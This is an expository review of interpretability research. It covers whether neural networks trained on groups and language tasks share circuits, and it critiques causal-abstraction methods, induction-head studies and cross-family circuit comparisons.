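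Whether the 45 unexplained networks use a different mechanism depends on the level of description. All 100 networks had neurons that used a single irrep and concentrated on cosets, which puts the rate of exceptions to this pattern below 3% with 95% confidence. The 45 networks were exceptions only at the level of the whole circuit.

This is also why agreement across seeds could not settle the earlier dispute. The matrix and coset accounts differ on how networks combine $x$ and $y$, but the same networks have the main regularities each team reported, so more seeds would have seemed to confirm both accounts.

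Stander and colleagues altered the networks, which ought to be a better test of the coset explanation, but the success of these interventions supports it only weakly. When Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still favored it. The interventions could have counted against the explanation if they had failed.

The proofs are more useful for claims of universality because they give a separate result for each network. They can narrow the claim that networks trained on $S_5$ use this circuit to the claim that about half of the networks trained in this way demonstrably come close to using it. A high bound shows that the explanation captures enough of the network's structure to make most of the work of checking the network unnecessary, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a good correlation. Another, equally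 compact description of the same network could still exist.

### Do approximate cosets cover every group?

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn circuits based on cosets or, more generally, approximate cosets. Their experiments covered only cyclic groups. For permutations, they relied on Stander and colleagues' work, which they describe as refuting the matrix account. They did not discuss Wu and colleagues' results, which had appeared seven months earlier.

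The neurons in all 100 networks did concentrate on cosets, so those results do not contradict the conjecture. But they make it less informative, because cosets alone were not enough to explain how a network gets the right answer, and networks with the same kind of coset neurons combined them in different ways. The permutation case supports the conjecture as a claim only about when neurons fire, but much less strongly as a claim about a shared algorithm.

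McCracken and colleagues think the conjecture is likely to hold because cyclic groups of prime size have the least structure of any group, while every finite group is contained in some permutation group. They acknowledge that they did not explore the groups between these extremes. The argument is not very strong, because a network trained on a small group need not use the same method as a network trained on a larger group that contains it. For example, $S_5$ contains the cyclic group of size five. Networks trained on $S_5$ use exact cosets, but the only cosets in a cyclic group of prime size are single elements and the whole group.

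The conjecture also needs a definition of approximate cosets for general groups. McCracken and colleagues suggest using distances on a Cayley graph, in which each element is a point and lines join elements that differ by one of a few chosen moves. The distances depend on the moves. In $S_5$, two permutations that differ by swapping places 1 and 5 are neighbours if every swap counts as a move, but seven steps apart if only swaps of adjacent places count. Choosing the moves after seeing a neuron's activations would make it much easier to fit the neuron to an approximate coset.

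Dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, are a good place to test the conjecture. The order of the moves matters, as it does for permutations. Chughtai and colleagues had already included polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and their measures fitted the matrix account there too. More recently, *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, reported that the inputs to neurons in MLPs concentrate on cosets and approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* extends the result to transformers. In its account, each cluster of neurons computes which class of elements contains the answer, and the logits add up the clusters' contributions. The number of clusters needed grows only logarithmically, as the number of frequencies does in modular addition.

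These results go well beyond the original evidence. Exact cosets would be especially informative because using a single irrep does not guarantee them. If the polygon has a prime number of sides, a neuron that uses a two-dimensional irrep can have a different input for every rotation and reflection. Its input is constant on pairs of elements only if one of the neuron's vectors lies along a mirror line of the polygon. The reported finding also covers approximate cosets, so it would be easier to assess if exact and approximate cosets were counted separately.

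McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) provide another test in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*. They studied groups whose elements are lists of numbers, each added modulo the same prime, and found that neurons fire only on coset structures and that the network as a whole uses a multidimensional Chinese Remainder Theorem. But any neuron with a single frequency is constant on cosets in such a group, so the coset finding adds little once we know that neurons have single frequencies. For example, with pairs of numbers modulo 5, a neuron with a single frequency might depend only on $g_1 + 2g_2$. It then gives the same value to (0, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 4), which form a subgroup.

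*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds* (2026) instead examines which concepts from group theory can be recovered from networks trained on cyclic, permutation and dihedral groups. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, could distinguish the members of certain subgroups but not the identity element. This suggests that the activations contain information about subgroups, though a probe cannot show that the network uses it.

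Irreps may be a better candidate for what networks share across groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on one irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The matrices describing the neuron's weights also reduce to products of two vectors, as Wu and colleagues observed on $S_5$. The proof relies on the same simplifications as for modular addition. The theorem does not require the vectors to belong to a $\rho$-set, so a network could satisfy it without neurons that are constant on cosets.

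Which irreps a network learns still seems to depend on the training setup. In that paper's experiments on $S_4$, networks learned higher-dimensional irreps more often, apparently because these irreps receive a larger share of the random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues' networks never learned the largest irrep of $S_5$. This variation is consistent with the claim that each neuron uses one irrep, but a single neuron that needed two would refute it. Narrow networks trained on modular addition come close to providing such a counterexample, because many of their neurons have a weaker second frequency.

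## Algorithms that fit networks unable to run them

When networks are too large to examine neuron by neuron, researchers often propose an algorithm first and then search the activations for something that behaves like the algorithm's variables. Finding the same algorithm in every network is informative only if the search would usually fail in networks that do not use it.

### Swapping values in an algorithm and a network

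The usual test of whether a network implements an algorithm comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network. Intervening means setting a variable in the algorithm, or a group of neurons in the network, to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run as usual.

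A standard example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. For example, the answer is yes for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but no for A, B, C, C. The natural algorithm stores whether each pair matches in two intermediate variables, then compares them.

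Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small hand-built network for this task. In a slightly simplified version, the objects are whole numbers from 1 to 9. Two neurons in the first layer compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which add up to $p = |x_1 - x_2|$. Two more do the same for the right pair and add up to $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. The output is

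$$\text{ReLU}\left(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\right),$$

where zero means yes and a positive number means no.

In this example, the base input is 3, 3, 5, 8. Only the left pair matches, so the algorithm returns no. The network has $p = 0$ and $q = 3$, and its output of 0.03 also means no. The source input is 2, 6, 4, 4, where only the right pair matches. An interchange intervention is a form of patching that copies one internal value from the source run into the base run, in both the algorithm and the network. In the algorithm, copying the left variable changes it from "match" to "no match". Neither pair then counts as a match, so the result becomes yes. In the network, the corresponding change replaces the activations of the first two neurons, 0 and 0, with their activations on the source input, 0 and 4. This gives $p = 4$ and $q = 3$, so the expression in brackets is −5.93, and the ReLU turns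 it into zero, which means yes. The algorithm and the network therefore agree after the intervention, even though both return no for each input on its own.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. The network passes the test if this accuracy is 100% over all possible swaps.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because they tend to spread each variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two neurons that together store two true-or-false inputs, rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if the activations sum to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. On the input (false, true), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. Copying the first neuron's value from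 (true, true) raises the sum to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" when the algorithm outputs "true". If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true" as well.

An alignment map generalises this step. It is a function $\varphi$ that translates a network's internal states into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Researchers apply it to the base and source states, copy the coordinates that stand for one variable, and translate the result back:

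$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{copied coordinates of } \varphi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{other coordinates of } \varphi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent to find the rotation that made the most swaps agree, without changing the network's weights. In a trained equality network with three layers of 16 neurons, a rotation of the first layer reached 100% agreement for the algorithm with two variables. The best alignment with unrotated neurons reached 73%. A rival algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near the chance level of 50%, so the method could distinguish at least some algorithms.

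A perfect score doesn't prove that a network has computed the variable being tested. In the same paper, the group trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other scored 100%. But the group could split the part of the network's state matched to that variable into two pieces that recorded only which two words appeared, and these pieces scored up to 98%. BERT may only have stored both words at that point and compared them later. The variable could still score 100%, because copying the two words would also copy the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the equality network, which is better evidence that the network had already computed whether the objects matched.

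### Why some map always exists

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be any invertible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that does the task, at least for swaps that copy values from real inputs.

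The assumptions are fairly mild. It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, which the group proves is almost certain for transformers with random weights. Every layer must also have states that lead to each possible answer. Finally, the network must be large enough to have room for each variable, and it must do the task correctly.

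The proof builds the map in two steps. No two inputs share a state, so each state identifies its input. The map can therefore give every state a code number and store such a code in every coordinate. The coordinate for "left pair matches" then contains enough information to determine whether the left pair matches, but it also contains everything else about the input.

The second step deals with swaps. Copying one coordinate from the source creates a mixture of codes that no single input would produce, and the inverse map can send this mixture to any unused state of the network. The codes identify the two inputs in the mixture, so the map can calculate the algorithm's answer and choose a state that makes the network give it. If 3, 3, 5, 8 takes its left variable from 2, 6, 4, 4, the map can choose any unused state that leads to yes. Such states never run out, because there are more real numbers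 than inputs. The map therefore carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen state into an answer.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. It also does not cover networks that fail the task, because when nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual wrong answers.

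### Fitting untrained networks

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues compared three options: no map, so that each variable had to match a set of neurons; linear maps of the kind Geiger and colleagues had used; and non-linear maps, built with an invertible neural network.

On hierarchical equality, the linear maps worked well in the early layers and much less well in the third, but the non-linear map was close to perfect in every layer. The drop with linear maps therefore may not show where the network keeps the two variables. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. The algorithm that stores only the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The group suspects that their invertible network was too small for it, since the information seems to be present in the states of the network being studied.

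The experiments on indirect object identification used models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people introduced, and it outputs the other person's name. With a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It also fitted the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less accurately than before their training. The researchers suggest that the states of these small models bunch together late in training and become harder for the map to read.

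The results over the course of training are more encouraging, because simpler maps suffice as training proceeds. This suggests that training does put the variable into a more accessible form. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance.

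Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map can be before its success stops counting as evidence. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Limiting the map's complexity may hide a real mechanism, but without a limit the test is uninformative. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

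In a further experiment, the powerful maps worked on sentences outside their training data but failed when those sentences contained new names. An algorithm based on the order of two names should work for any names, so the maps had probably learned facts about particular names.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

The problem also has sources other than powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standard criteria single out one explanation even for a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

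They first tested each of the network's circuits by deleting every neuron and connection outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR without errors. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two candidates and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

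There are probably fewer distinct explanations than circuits, because some circuits differ only in connections the network does not need. If there are five such connections, a circuit can include or omit each one, which gives 32 versions of the same explanation. But this redundancy does not explain how two different algorithms can both match the same network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues, borrowing a term from statistics, say that the explanation is not identifiable.

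The problem grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

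Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for someone who wants to use one network, but it is less helpful for claims of universality. If several incompatible algorithms fit every network, finding one of them everywhere does not show that it is the mechanism the networks share. Someone who tested only that algorithm would not know that the others fit just as well.

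### Keeping the map linear

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store information along straight directions in the space of activations. The hypothesis is plausible because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information in this form. Geiger, Harding and Icard also write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. But they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, so a linear search can miss a variable that is there.

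They do not think the definition of implementation should limit which maps are allowed. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem long before, arguing that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others hoped to avoid this by requiring the causal structure to match too. The new theorem suggests that this requirement is not enough.

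Geiger, Harding and Icard give a simple case of a match that seems wrong. Their circuit for hierarchical equality has three parts. The first checks whether the left pair matches, the second computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the third copies this answer to the output. No part checks the right pair, but the left pair's result and the final answer together determine whether it matches. A change of variables therefore turns the circuit into the natural algorithm with two equality checks. However, setting the "left pair" variable in the new description means replacing the rules of two parts in the original circuit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point formally, showing that agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is.

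They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every implementation is a good explanation. If we cared only about one fixed set of inputs, they argue, a map that gives perfect control would be almost all we could ask for. But we usually also want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child uses the natural algorithm to compare shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare arrows. An explanation that relies on a contrived map gives no reason to expect this.

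This distinction is sensible and fits the failure on new names very well. But researchers who claim that networks share a mechanism mean the explanatory kind of implementation, so they still have to show that they have found it. The paper is less convincing when it plays down the practical threat. It describes the required maps as strikingly hard for Sutter and colleagues to learn. That was true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but the other maps reached high scores even on random networks.

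### Spurious pathways through linear maps

A more serious problem for the linear restriction is that linear maps can connect two unrelated things inside a network and make them look like one mechanism, as *Parasite Features* showed (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026).

Suppose that one coordinate of a language model's state, $g$, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and that no later part of the model uses it. Another coordinate, $n$, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". All the sentences have singular subjects, so $n = -1$. Now take the linear map

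$$(g,\ n) \mapsto (g,\ n - g).$$

The map turns the state (−1, −1), from a sentence about a man, into (−1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman gives (1, 0), which the inverse map turns into (1, 1). Because $n$ has changed from −1 to 1, the model now writes "are". The link between gender and number exists only in the map, which stores number as a difference from gender, but it can make the model appear to use plural verbs after feminine subjects.

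The group proved that an invertible linear map can make such a link whenever one direction separates the inputs by a wide enough margin and another steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They then found the link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates. Rotations alone had a much weaker effect.

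The group's other main example is an algorithm that, unlike that implausible rule of grammar, people had taken seriously. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units add up to more than 9, so they carry a one to the tens. If a model computes this carry, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. A benchmark for interpretability methods had listed the carry as a variable that Llama 3.1 8B might compute. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. However, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by ten. The same kind of map could also link the carry to changes in the answer other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

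The group then deleted the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The group notes that other parts of the model may have made up for the loss, but it is hard to argue that the model normally relies on this pathway. In a genuine case, subject-verb agreement, the separating and steering directions were not at right angles.

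The carrying algorithm also shows the limits of judging an algorithm by whether it predicts new answers. It predicts the model's ordinary sums almost perfectly, because the model adds correctly. The gender rule fails the same test immediately, since the model does not write "the woman are".

### Controls for a claim about many networks

If a search fits an algorithm to untrained networks as well as to trained ones, its success has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence of a shared mechanism. A claim that an algorithm is robust across networks therefore needs a stated limit on the map between algorithm and network, and a control that runs the same search on untrained networks with the same amount of data. Only the gap between the trained and untrained scores supports the claim. On the equality task, a score of 100% is much weaker evidence if untrained networks score over 80% than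 if they score 50%.

The untrained networks should also be the same size as the trained ones. When Geiger and colleagues ran a control of this sort in 2023, their search for rotations stayed at chance on small random networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input of 16 numbers. They presented the control as a check that the method cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The result also means that a larger network can be easier to fit simply because it offers more directions to search. If an algorithm fits better as networks grow, a mechanism may seem to become clearer with scale when only the search has become easier. The counts from Méloux and colleagues are consistent with this.

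An untrained control probably would not expose a spurious fit for the carry or the gender rule, since both rely on directions that a model is likely to learn during training. In such cases, researchers can try to fit a trained network to an algorithm that it certainly does not use. If "feminine subjects take plural verbs" fits about as well as the real hypothesis, then the real hypothesis's fit is little evidence that the network uses it.

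A third option is to build networks whose algorithms are known. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six transformers by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each they generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. Their test compares two networks without identifying their algorithms. It changes parts of one network that do not affect the task, then uses linear maps between internal states to measure whether the changed network is closer to the original than to the other network. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different ways of sorting and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can therefore provide evidence against a shared mechanism,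 although trained networks may differ in subtler ways than six programs designed to be different. The intermediate score for the sorting programs also shows that whether two networks use "the same algorithm" can depend on the level of description.

The theorem applies when the evidence for a mechanism is that some map exists, but not when a claim specifies the weights or activations directly. Anyone can check the hand-built equality network by reading its weights, without searching for a map. McCracken and colleagues' formula for a neuron in modular addition is similarly explicit, and a neuron with random weights would almost never fit it. The theorem also doesn't affect Wu and colleagues' guarantees for permutation networks, because their program calculates them from the weights. Such claims can still fail because the description is too broad, as with approximate cosets, but not because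 a flexible map produced the fit.

Circuits in language models are an intermediate case. The theorem does not undermine the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, because they did not train a map to find it. But the finding that one network can contain many working circuits still applies to their result.

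## Language-model circuits across sizes and families

Researchers who think language models share circuits usually start with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the score of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. This works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

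### Why induction heads became the standard example

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head adds information about each token to the position after it. In "the cat sat. The cat", for example, the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head attends to the position with this information and copies its token, "sat", to the output. A transformer with only one layer can't implement this circuit, because the second head needs the first head's output as its input.

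"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers of different sizes, trained on different datasets, and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. It measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. When a change to the architecture made the heads form at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too. Researchers could detect induction heads automatically, and the heads might explain in-context learning, one of the most useful abilities of language models.

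Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large models. In the small models, they could read the two-head circuit from the weights. This was too difficult in large models, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. A head in a large model could meet this definition using a different circuit.

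Later experiments provided causal evidence for some larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes disabling every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then testing how well the models predicted artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way to do part of the task. Disabling the same number of other randomly chosen heads had little or no effect. These sequences suit induction heads particularly well, so the result does not show that the heads are equally important in ordinary text.

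*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) offers some theory about why induction heads form. It proves that in a simplified transformer with a minimal copying task, training changes the weights along only 19 directions. In the paper's experiments, three of these directions accounted for the induction head's emergence. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the input length. As with the proofs for modular addition, the result extends to other networks only if they resemble the simplified one. It also suggests that models of different sizes may form induction heads at similar times partly because they share a training setup.

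### Heads change while the steps remain

Copying is easy for a model to learn, but a circuit with several steps can differ between models in more ways. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is useful for this because its developers released 154 snapshots of each model, taken over 300 billion tokens of training.

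The group used four tasks: indirect object identification (the task with John, Mary and the drink), choosing a pronoun to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. To find a circuit, they estimated how much corrupting each connection between components would change the model's performance. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the performance.

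The important kinds of attention head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads usually formed soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion, while the models were learning to identify the indirect object or just before. But individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which had helped the model continue sequences such as days of the week, stopped doing so late in training, just as a head six layers later became better at it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

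Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, so they first worked out the indirect object circuit at the end of training. It had much the same three steps as in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, passing this information through S-inhibition heads, and copying the other name to the output. In Pythia, the first step uses both duplicate-token heads and induction heads, and the last uses both name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the repeated name.

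For each step of the algorithm, the group disabled the heads expected to carry it out. They then divided the effect on the output by the effect of disabling everything that could have influenced that step. A score of 100% would mean that the expected heads accounted for the entire effect. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and the last step scored above 70%. None of the scores shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

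This is a better test than checking that every model gives the right answer. If a model had switched to a different algorithm, the expected heads would have accounted for less of the effect, even with correct answers. But at a score of 50%, heads that are not part of the algorithm account for the other half of the effect, and those heads could differ from model to model.

One exception was the 160-million-parameter model, which had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though the larger models did. Another was that copy-suppression heads do much the same thing in Pythia and GPT-2 small but have opposite effects on the task. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the correct name, which makes the answer worse, while in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps.

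Larger models used more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks. In the pronoun task, the set of components sometimes changed considerably even late in training, and only the more abstract description of the circuit stayed the same.

Tigges and colleagues point out that they studied a single family, whose members share an architecture and training setup, and only tasks that small models can do. They think harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. The study also included only one model of each size, though with multiple snapshots, so it provides little evidence about how often another seed would produce a different algorithm.

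### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott (2025) asks in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* which models a finding like this applies to. A model depends on its architecture, starting weights and dataset, and researchers can vary all three almost without limit. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. The available models are not a random sample, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

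A claim that two models have the same circuit also needs a definition of "same". Matching heads by number does not work, because their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Neuroscientists compare cells in different brains by their function, connections, timing and gene expression, and Trott adapts this approach to propose five kinds of correspondence between circuits. Two circuits may have parts with the same function, be in the same position (measured by layer number or relative depth), or develop at the same point in training. Their parts may also have the same relations to other parts, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head. The circuits may also have the same configuration, meaning that they occupy similar regions in the space of possible weights or activations.

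Circuits can match in some of these ways but not others. For example, the name movers that Tigges and colleagues tracked kept their function and relations while their position changed. Trott considers only a match in function strictly necessary, but argues that matching in other ways strengthens the case that two circuits are the same. According to Trott, induction heads do well on all five except configuration.

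Trott tested two of the five, timing and position, on previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Trott used nine seeds at each size and could therefore separate the effect of the seed from the effect of size, which Tigges and colleagues could not. At 16 points in training, Trott gave each model ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the immediately preceding token.

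Strong previous-token attention consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance in the strength of that attention. The curves for models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, previous-token heads emerged slightly earlier, strengthened faster, and ended up stronger.

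The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent. Among the 14-million-parameter models, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. It was also inconsistent across model sizes, although attention to the previous token tended to peak around the middle layers.

The correlations make the timing look more precise than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, and the snapshots around the rise were about a factor of two apart. All the models also learned from the same data, which alone could explain why their curves rise at similar times. Olsson and colleagues' models came from a different developer, so the agreement with them is useful, though only approximate.

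The result for position affects how to read other comparisons. Bali and colleagues matched heads only within the same layer, so if one copy has its previous-token head in layer 3 and another in layer 4, their method counts a difference where Trott's would find the same kind of head in both. Trott's method can make the opposite error, because it measures only where heads attend. A head can attend to the previous token without the model using the result, so the study does not establish that these heads have the same function.

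### The same task in three families

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that are alike except in size and seed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models from different training pipelines, each using about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B was trained on the same kind of data as OLMo, but it contains 64 alternative "expert" networks and sends each token through only eight of them.

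Xu gave each model 500 indirect object sentences and selected heads by where they attend. S-inhibition heads, for instance, attend from the end of the sentence to the repeated name. Xu then replaced the output of all the selected heads with its average and recorded the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
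| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

The most important type of head differed in each model. As a control, Xu also disabled ten random sets of heads in the same layers. Disabling OLMoE's name movers lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for the random sets. Disabling OLMo's name movers lowered it by 17 points, but this result is much less convincing because the random sets lowered it by almost 10 points on average and their effects varied widely.

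The Pythia results seem to contradict those of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy-suppression heads are responsible for most of the last step. When Xu disabled the name movers in Pythia, accuracy went up. This is probably in part because Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if disabling it hurt performance, whereas Xu chose the five heads with the strongest attention pattern, regardless of their effect. Other heads may also have compensated for the disabled ones, as they did in GPT-2 small. When Xu disabled the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's accuracy fell by 53 points and it began to favour the wrong name. This suggests that the late heads do matter, but that disabling one type at a time can hide their effect.

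The choice of measure also makes the models look more different than they are. Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the right name has a higher logit than every other token, including words that are not names. OLMoE gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of sentences, but its accuracy was only 58.6% because another word often had the highest logit. Disabling its S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the average gap between the two names' logits from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore seem to help in all three models, though they are the most important type in only one.

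Xu repeated the experiment with three more tasks. In the task about the dates of a war, all three models started at 99.6% accuracy. Disabling five heads that attend to the starting year lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points. Disabling the heads selected in the same way lowered OLMo's by less than one point and OLMoE's by about five. In OLMo, disabling the heads still changed the scores, but not enough to change many answers.

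Xu overstates the disagreement between models by concluding that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with a similar effect. In a task about which person lives in which city, previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo and OLMoE, and disabling them lowered accuracy by 32 and 38 points respectively. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small favours the right name on only 57% of sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 99.3%. Xu's prompts or scoring must differ from theirs in some important way, and until someone finds out how, Xu's exact numbers for the other models deserve some caution.

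### Attention type or size

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a model's type of attention affects its circuits more than its size does. An attention head uses queries and keys to determine which tokens it attends to, and values to determine what information it brings over from them. In Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 family uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory.

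Venkatesh took three models from each family and disabled each model's most important heads one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table shows how many heads had to be disabled.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
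| Factual recall | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The families clearly differ, and size makes no comparable difference within either. (For factual recall in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper gives two figures for the number of removals, one and eight.) But each type of attention comes from a single family, so the six models provide only one comparison between types. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

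The removals may not be equivalent, either. Venkatesh notes that disabling one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In the largest Qwen2.5 model, seven heads share each set, so six removals could affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that Pythia 6.9B needed on the same task. This could account for much of the difference on repeated tokens, but not the difference on factual recall.

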